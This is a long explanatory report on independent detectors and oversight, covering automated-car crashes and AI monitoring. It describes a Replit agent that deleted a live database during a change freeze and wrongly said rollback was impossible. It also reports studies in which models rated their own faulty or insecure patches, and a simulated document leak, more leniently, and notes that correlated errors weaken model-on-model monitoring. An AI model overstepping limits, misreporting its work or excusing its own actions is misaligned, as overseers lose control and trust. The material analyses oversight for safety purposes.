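If stopping would be dangerous, a backup system can keep a car driving. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires the entire switch to the backup to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval. The car then has more time to pull over, but that time is still limited. ISO's guidelines on ISO 26262 discuss the fault-tolerant time interval together with a second interval for emergency operation.

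Different tasks can also run at different speeds. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the world keeps changing while a robot senses and computes, so a correct action can be out of date before the robot carries it out. A robot can plan its task slowly as long as it corrects its grip quickly, and a car can take a second to choose a new route if a simpler function can brake within a tenth of a second.

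#### Holding still until movement is safe

The time available to detect a fault and act on it is longest when the car is already stationary. If someone is lying under the car, further injury would come from the car moving, so there is time to act for as long as it stays still. The Cruise robotaxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, which left almost no time.

A hold would keep the car still by default until an independent source, such as a sensor under the car or a person with a suitable view, confirmed that it could move safely. A slow detector would then be acceptable, because a late or missing answer would delay the car instead of causing an injury.

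The hold disrupts traffic more the more often it applies. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sets off from rest 200 times a day, the confirming sensor wrongly prevents one start in 100, and each error takes a minute to resolve. The fleet would block lanes for a total of about 33 hours a day. Applying the hold only after a collision would avoid nearly all of these delays, but it would not protect someone lying beside a waiting car, the situation in Zoox's 2025 recall. A compromise would be to require a quick automatic check before ordinary starts and a person's approval after any contact.

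Holding a car still can also create danger, sometimes within seconds. On a motorway, a vehicle 200 metres behind and travelling at 100 km/h reaches the stopped car in about 7 seconds. In a city, a stationary car may block an ambulance, as San Francisco's emergency services complained. If each car must wait for an answer from a remote centre before moving, a network failure could leave the whole fleet standing in the road at once. Holding still is therefore easiest to justify when there is specific evidence that someone may be under or touching the car, and the car has not stopped somewhere immediately dangerous.

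### When the system is a software agent

The same inequality applies to AI agents that work on computers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software and infrastructure. The paper reconstructs the company's safeguards from public documents and does not confirm that the hazards it identifies occur in practice.

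One of these hazards arises when the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The corresponding rule is that oversight must be faster than the agent for "any safety-relevant action". People must have time to detect a harmful action, decide what to do and stop its effects before the damage is done.

Each stage of stopping an AI agent can also fail. A warning may sit in a queue, which delays detection. The overseers may recognise that they need to stop the agent, but the company's procedure may take too long. Even a prompt stop can be too late if automated systems have already spread the harmful code, or if programs that the agent started keep running without it.

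According to the public documents, human review starts about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. That may be quick enough for a short task, but some agents work for hours or a whole day. If an agent deletes a backup five minutes into a six-hour session, nearly six and a half hours pass before anyone looks at the deletion.

Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent down or holding back its outputs until oversight catches up. In their scenario, a person already has to approve code before it enters the shared codebase. But the separate monitor runs only after the session ends, so its risk score may arrive after the code is in use. Holding back the code would protect against what the monitor finds only if the hold lasted until the score arrived.

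Stopping an agent too early can also do damage. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of interrupting an operation with several steps, which can leave it half finished and the system corrupted. False alarms can also make people less willing to act on later alarms. Holding back outputs for review causes more delay as use grows. If agents produce 50 changes a day and reviewers can check 40, the queue grows by 10 a day, and reviewers come under increasing pressure to check less carefully.

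Holding only consequential actions would shorten the queue, but if the agent decides which actions are consequential, one misjudgement can lead it to take a harmful action and also let that action skip the hold. A fixed rule that always holds deletions, permission changes and changes to the monitoring software would not depend on the agent's judgement, although it would miss dangerous actions that nobody had thought to list.

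## Can people serve as the independent detector?

Designers often make a person the last detector because human eyes and judgement seem separate from the machine's, but human reviewers can fall behind an AI agent. A person is an independent detector only if they have their own source of information, a reason to look that does not depend on the system detecting a problem, the power to stop the system, and enough time and attention to use that power.

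People around an automated car rarely have all of these. Time and attention vary with the situation, but the rest depends largely on the person's role:

| Person | Source of information | Reason to look | Power to stop the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or test operator in the car | Their own eyes and ears | Their own watchfulness, or an alert from the car | Brake pedal and steering wheel |
| Remote assistant | The car's cameras and microphones | Usually a question from the car | Often limited to answering the question |
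| Remote driver | The car's cameras and microphones | Usually a request for help | Direct control, over a mobile network |
| Bystander | Their own eyes and ears | Whatever they happen to notice | Usually none |

### The last detector in the Uber crash

The experimental Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had a test operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, reconstructs the last seconds. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h at night as the woman pushed her bicycle across the road.

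| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2–2.7 s | The classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classes her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
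| 1.2 s | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Pause ends; the software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages because the operator is steering | Turns the wheel |
| 0 s | Impact at 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 s later |

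Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. The design therefore relied on the operator to handle the emergency, but the car first alerted her a fifth of a second before impact.

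If the vehicle had braked steadily at 7 m/s², the software's limit, from the start of the pause, the impact speed would have dropped to about 29 km/h. The software could not have achieved even that, because it also limited how quickly braking could increase and needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength.

Volvo's factory emergency brake might have done better. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With the factory brake on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But when the British test centre Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the factory brake also avoided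 the collision or slowed the car considerably.

An attentive operator wouldn't have needed an alert. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view, so the NTSB estimated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The lower figure seems cautious, because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds that remained when it came out of a bend. Braking also delays the car's arrival, and allowing for this gives about 2.6 seconds.

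But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. In-car video shows that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, who also had to record events on a tablet. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

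Detector designers can learn more from Uber's decisions than from the operator's lapse. The company had removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's automatic brake and programmed its own software to pause before acting, which left more to one person's attention. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's brake could stay on. It also phased out the pause and added a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

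### How long people take to respond

Even a willing driver needs time to take back control from a self-driving car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

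Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases from the literature. The average takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another analysis covers 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, for which they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. They warn that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators, where much of this research takes place.

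A car that allows only the average response time will also leave some drivers unprepared, because most people respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer. Researchers often test a limit of 7 seconds, and the studies in the review recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. If the car gives much more time, drivers may mistake the very early request for a false alarm.

These times are far too long for the car that is travelling at 50 km/h when it finds a person 20 metres ahead and has 0.45 seconds to detect and decide. A takeover request is useful for hazards the car can predict well in advance, such as the end of its mapped area.

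Takeover times also apply only when the car makes a request. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real vehicles drifted out of their lanes and requested a takeover only about half a second before crossing the line. Anyone who waited for the request would nearly always act too late, so drivers had to notice the drift themselves.

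### Attention when almost nothing happens

People struggle to notice rare problems without a prompt, even when they try. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, and *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* notes that researchers have replicated this many times. The decline can start sooner. In two experiments in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, people followed a target in a driving-like task while watching for other signals, and their performance worsened during sessions of about 12 minutes.

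*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out that some studies find no decline in vigilance over time, and that demanding and undemanding tasks can both make performance worse. Giving operators more to do is therefore not a reliable way to prevent boredom.

Waiting can itself slow a person's reactions. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simulated aircraft autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change it made followed a rule. The gaps between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and the volunteers reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The sample was small, and the volunteers were all between 24 and 31. A test operator may also wait weeks for a real emergency, and the experiment can't show how attentive someone would be after that long.

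People are also poor judges of their own readiness. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports on a study at Macquarie University in Australia. Drivers who used automation recognised hazards more slowly than those who drove themselves, and overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond.

That finding affects how to read studies of better alerts. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who supervised automated vehicles rated their own awareness of the situation higher on a questionnaire when they received alerts through touch, without any increase in workload. Detection times and missed hazards would be stronger evidence than self-ratings.

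Even though a person has their own eyes, their attention can also depend on the system they monitor. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting automation failures when the automation rarely fails. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Better software can therefore reduce the coverage of its human detector, much as extra training reduced the coverage of the emergency brake in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations.

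### The case for keeping a person

Drivers often act before the car prompts them. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 6,206 that happened while the car was following its lane or another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. Of the takeovers in which drivers braked or steered, 65.6% began before the assistance system disengaged.

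This shows that drivers frequently use their own view of the road instead of waiting for a request to take over. The car had not necessarily missed a danger each time, since some drivers may have been overcautious and touching the brake can itself switch off the assistance. The data contain only takeovers, so they don't measure how many hazards drivers missed.

The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest projected time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the projected time reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou conclude that safety assessments should continue after the assistance disengages, while the driver's braking response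 is still developing.

Even an inattentive person can add protection if other detectors stay in place. Suppose an emergency brake catches 85% of the driving software's dangerous failures, about the share of simulated crashes that Volvo's brake avoided. Suppose also that an operator looks away 34% of the time, at moments unrelated to the hazards, and otherwise always responds in time. The brake alone misses 15% of the failures, while the brake and operator together miss about 5%. But if the company switches off the brake because it has an operator, 34% of the failures are missed.

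The assumptions overstate how well the operator would perform, since people who are looking may still react too late. The example still shows why the evidence on vigilance counts against relying on a person alone but not against having one. A company that adds a person also has to avoid treating that as a reason to remove another safeguard.

### A wrong answer to the car's question

Fewer automated cars now have anyone inside who could intervene, so human help increasingly comes from a distance. Among light vehicles in crashes that companies reported to NHTSA, the share with no safety driver rose from 5% in the second half of 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025 (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*). This rise mostly reflects the growth of driverless services, so it is weak evidence of how many crashes safety drivers prevent.

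On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, which requires traffic in both directions to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

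Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi moved. Being at the scene evidently didn't guarantee the right decision. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake or determined a probable cause, and its findings are still preliminary.

In this case, the software had reached a safe state and a person took it out. The agent also lacked most of what makes a human detector independent. The agent looked because the car sent a question, and could presumably see the street only through the car's cameras. The agent did have power over the car, but used it most consequentially to let the car proceed.

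Relying on the software to request help also limits how many mistakes people can catch. Suppose the driving software is about to make 100 dangerous mistakes and is uncertain enough to request help with 40 of them. If remote staff respond correctly to 95% of those requests, they prevent 38 of the mistakes. Perfect staff would prevent only two more, because the other 60 mistakes would never reach them. Preventing any of those 60 would require a person who watches without waiting for a request, or a separate detector that can request help.

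All seven automated-vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey began investigating in February 2026 said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But the Austin robotaxi followed such advice. When a car requests help because its software can't tell whether a bus's signals are on, that software is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

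It would help to require a second person's agreement before an answer lets the car pass a school bus, while letting an answer that keeps the car still take effect at once. Two people looking at the same unclear image could easily make the same mistake, so the second person should ideally look at a different camera view without seeing the first person's answer.

### What remote staff did after a collision

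Eleven days later, on 23 January, another Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the robotaxi was travelling at 27 km/h, braked, hit the child and stopped almost immediately in its lane. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

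A remote agent in Novi then called the emergency services and later directed the robotaxi to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. These findings are also preliminary. Waymo, the company under investigation, says that the car slowed to less than 10 km/h before the impact and that its own model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

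The work was better divided here than in Austin. The software handled the braking, which had to happen too quickly for a remote person to help, and the person handled the emergency call and the move to the kerb. At Cruise, remote staff saw and heard the crash but could not prevent the dragging, because the car pulled over without waiting for them. Remote staff can do much more if they have a minute to look rather than a second, provided that the car stays still while they do.

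### Delay, qualifications and remote driving

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can work out how often these staff correct the software or make mistakes of their own.

The companies that gave figures for delay reported that a signal takes, on average, about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to travel one way between a vehicle and remote staff. Waymo reported 0.15 seconds for staff in the United States and 0.25 seconds for staff overseas. May Mobility gave a worst case of 0.5 seconds. Tesla and the truck company Aurora gave no figures.

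A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres during a quarter-second delay, which matters a great deal to someone steering it remotely. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but finds no equivalent limit for remote assistance. When a stationary car is waiting for an answer, the transmission delay is usually much shorter than the time a person needs to understand the scene. The report raises the question of whether an outdated image could have misled the agent in Austin. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely explanation, because the car had been standing still and the stop arms were still out when it drove on.

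Local knowledge may matter more. About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need a local driving licence but not an American one. The report found no other company with this policy. Rules about school buses differ between countries, so the concern is reasonable. But the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, and NTSB does not report what licence the agent held. The report is also a political document that argues for federal rules, and it does not compare the error rates of staff with and without American licences.

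Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis at up to 16 km/h. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin under remote driving, both with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator hit a barricade at a construction site at about 14 km/h.

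We can't estimate a crash rate from these two crashes because the number of remote drives is unknown. They do show that a remote driver who controls the car is no longer just a detector and can cause a crash, so something else has to detect the driver's mistakes. An emergency brake that works regardless of who is driving, even at walking pace, could do this.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

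Remote assistance works only if enough people are free to answer. A power cut can turn off traffic lights across a large area, leading many cars to request help within minutes of each other. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, so many Waymo cars blocked the streets that the company had to temporarily suspend service, KQED reports.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) mentions a company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. Suppose such a team serves 1,000 cars and each answer takes a minute. If every car asks for help twice an hour, at random times, about 33 operators are busy on average. But if all 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, each operator has about 14 requests and the last cars wait about 14 minutes.

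Staffing plans based on ordinary days therefore overestimate human coverage when a single event affects the whole fleet. More staff would shorten the queue, but the cars also need to safely handle the most predictable causes, such as dark traffic lights, on their own.

### Bystanders and emergency responders

People near the car can notice an accident without its cameras or its questions. After the Cruise crash, a bystander's call brought help. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, came to rest on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. According to KQED, a passer-by heard screaming and called for help. The car stayed on the passenger's foot until emergency responders lifted it off. Waymo said that the passenger had opened the door at 56 km/h and tried to get out before the car stopped.

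The passer-by had independent information and a reason to look, but no control over the car. A person on the pavement can shout, call an emergency number or stand in front of the vehicle. Standing in front works only if the driving software detects the person, so it fails in the cases where a separate detector would be most useful. It also puts a second person in danger.

Emergency responders have more options, but these take time. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* reviews, responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand before they could deal with a stopped vehicle. They may already be busy with a fire or an injured person.

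Outsiders are better at detecting mistakes that a whole fleet repeats. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass stopped school buses, and said an update had reached all of them by mid-November. But the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing traffic, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta reported six. NHTSA opened a new investigation in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after its release (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

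The bus cameras were independent of Waymo's sensors, software and staff, and could reveal violations even when the robotaxi had not sent a query. They let regulators check Waymo's claim that it had fixed the problem, but they could not stop a car in time to protect a child.

Bystanders could also have a button on the outside of a robotaxi that keeps it from moving off, much as factory machines often have an emergency stop button within reach of anyone nearby. The button could work only when the car is stationary, so that nobody could use it to make a moving car brake suddenly. Pranksters might press it to block traffic, and a remote agent would have to decide when to release the car. That agent could make the same kind of mistake as the agent in Austin, so they should have to check the space around and under the car first, and preferably get confirmation from someone standing next to it.

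## Can a language model check itself or another model?

The cameras on Austin's school buses could test Waymo's claim about its software because they recorded the street themselves. A language model that reviews another model's work usually reads only what that model wrote.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, changes a company's billing program, and the change makes the program charge some customers twice. Developers have four common ways of using a model to look for such a mistake:

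| Arrangement | What the reviewer works from | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its change in the same conversation | The change and everything that led up to it | The model and the conversation |
| A fresh copy reviews the change | The change, pasted into a new conversation | The model |
| A different model reviews the change | The change, pasted into a new conversation | Often much of the training data |
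| A probe reads a model's internal activity | Numbers inside the network while it processes the text | Whatever the network has misunderstood |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal numbers, such as whether a claim is true. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers layer several safeguards so that one may succeed where another fails. The layers add less protection if they miss the same mistakes.

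### Rating a change in the conversation that produced it

It is cheapest to have an agent review its change on the spot, because the model has already processed the text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested what this does to the review. They had ten models from 2024 and 2025 judge actions in three positions:

- Same turn: the model writes a patch (a change to a program) and rates it in one reply.
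- Next turn: the patch stands in the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: the user pastes the patch into a new conversation and asks for a rating.

In one test, the models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how correct each patch was. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the patch. Out of 100 such pairs, the model put about 1 in the wrong order in a fresh context and about 11 in the same reply.

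Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. The bias raised ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones, so it was largest where a detector is most needed. In another test, the researchers used hidden comments in the code to instruct the model to write something insecure, and kept the cases where it complied. In one setting, the bias made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, a Claude model sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

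Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling it who wrote the patch also made little difference. In a fresh context, the average ratings for "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" were within about half a point of each other. The bias seems to come from the patch's position in the conversation, where it acts like a commitment that later answers stay consistent with. Pasting the patch into a new conversation removes that commitment. Nobody has yet established the mechanism inside the network.

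#### Why ready-made examples miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of good and bad patches. This is convenient because the right answers are already known, but the patches were written by people or other models rather than the agent itself. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patches into the same two positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that same-conversation review works well, and might set the approval threshold too low for the agent's own patches.

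A test can reveal a model's bias in judging its own actions only if the model has just produced them. Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulations led to similar advice, because an emergency brake's coverage depended on which controller's mistakes it had to catch. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, so the size of the bias in a day-long agent session is unknown.

### What a fresh copy still shares

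A fresh copy of the model has not already committed to an answer, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge. If those gaps include the fact that a payment service automatically repeats failed charges, neither copy will identify why customers pay twice.

The evidence that a fresh session also helps a model find errors is weaker than it first looked. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed the method and reported a clear advantage over review in the same session. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reanalyzed the records without one run of doubtful origin, and most of this advantage disappeared. Fresh-session review scored 28.6% and same-session review 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. A second round of review in the same session did significantly worse than fresh-session review.

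Song's finding may not contradict that of Khullar and colleagues. The errors in Song's material were planted in separate sessions, so the reviewing model may have had little bias in their favor, much as with ready-made patches.

Song's experiment also tested outside reviewers. It used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors between them. When a different model, GPT-5.4, did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone found about 52%, which is not significantly less than the mixed pair. A small outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20% of the errors per session, compared with 28% for same-session self-review, though a larger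 share of the errors it reported were real.

The mixed pair's misses were not independent either. Its two reviews found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors. Together they found 57%, but they would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent. These percentages are rough, because a program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by keywords, and other runs of the same two reviewers found as little as 45%.

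### Different companies, similar mistakes

Much larger comparisons also find that models from different developers share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

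A model acting as a judge marks another model's wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, sometimes marking correct answers as wrong.

High agreement alone does not prove that models share mistakes, since two accurate models will mostly agree because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

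similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

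Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across 130 models, those from different developers were more similar the more capable they were.

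Weaker evidence comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction.

All of these models are now fairly old, and most of the tests used multiple-choice questions. Similarity among wrong answers also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Better models may make far fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

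### Why changing the model family helped so little

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models falsely agree, meaning that both accept the same false claim. A system that looks for disagreement raises no alarm in these cases. They tested 15 models that anyone can download, from five families, each a single developer's series, such as Llama or Qwen. The models judged claims from five collections, on subjects ranging from number comparisons to film reviews.

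Errors in the models' judgements, as read by probes, had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet false agreement was only slightly less common between different families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% within the same family. With a second type of probe, the correlation was also lower between different families, but false agreement was slightly more common, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

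The joint-failure formula explains why. Some false agreement would occur even if the errors were independent, because each model makes many errors. This accounted for about half of the total, and choosing a model from a different family does not reduce it. Two of the five families also contributed only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other.

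Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer who needs a second model learns more by testing candidate pairs on realistic claims than by checking which company made each model.

Reading the models' internal activity did not make their errors more independent either. False agreement was 13.3% with the models' yes-or-no answers and 9.1% with probes, when both were adjusted to accept claims equally often. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and they had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. A probe may recover information that the model's answer leaves out, but that information still comes from a network that may have processed the claim incorrectly.

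### When accuracy is worth more than difference

Suppose the monitored model accepts 20% of false claims, and a developer can choose one of three checkers. The joint-failure formula gives the values in the last column.

| Checker | False claims it accepts | Error correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
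| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Halving the checker's error rate helps more here than switching to a different model family. This assumes the correlation stays at 0.36 as the checker improves. Kim and colleagues' results suggest it may rise, but the checker from a different family would be the better choice only if the correlation exceeded about 0.51.

When errors are rare, the correlation between the models' errors matters more. If the monitored model and the checker from a different family each accepted 1 false claim in 1,000, and the more accurate checker accepted 1 in 2,000, both pairs would let through about 2.5 in 10,000, so the greater accuracy would give almost no advantage. A more accurate checker is therefore the better choice while checkers still make many mistakes, but the case for it is weaker at the very low failure rates that safety functions usually need.

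### Finding contradictions without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone who knows which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues devised a check that doesn't require this. Both models separately judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and a researcher can detect it without knowing which claim is false.

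Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The check counts only these 6, so it shows that false agreement is at least 6%, while the true figure is 10%.

In the other 4 pairs, both models label the false claim true and the true claim false, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. For example, both accept that 61 is above 72 and reject the claim that it is below 72. These answers are consistent with each other but wrong. Without an answer key, a flip looks the same as a correct answer, just as two temperature sensors that drift by the same amount still agree.

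The check is therefore least informative for consistent models. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the collection. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it found only 5% to 39% on three of the four collections. A result of zero can mean that two models share no errors or that all their shared errors are flips. The check also needs the claims in each pair to be true opposites. If a badly worded pair contains two true claims, a model is right to accept both, but the check counts an error.

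The probes' confidence can help find some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. Of the tenth that came closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. This ranking would make human review more efficient, but it cannot find errors that both probes accept confidently.

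### An agent that was wrong about its own damage

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. In posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. The rollback worked when he tried it anyway.

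The agent had overstated the damage, which can be as harmful as hiding it, since a user who believed the agent might have abandoned recoverable data. The agent also called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", but admitting the mistake did not make its account of the consequences accurate. Better evidence was available outside the conversation. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes.

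Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent deleted data from the live database. The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. The separation protects live data even when the agent's reports are wrong.

### Evidence from outside the model

Many models write down their reasoning before they act. This can help a monitor, but the written reasoning is becoming less complete as models solve more problems without writing out the steps. A monitor can also use evidence that does not depend on the agent's account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists database fields, test results, records of changed files, and checksums, which are short codes used to check whether a file has changed.

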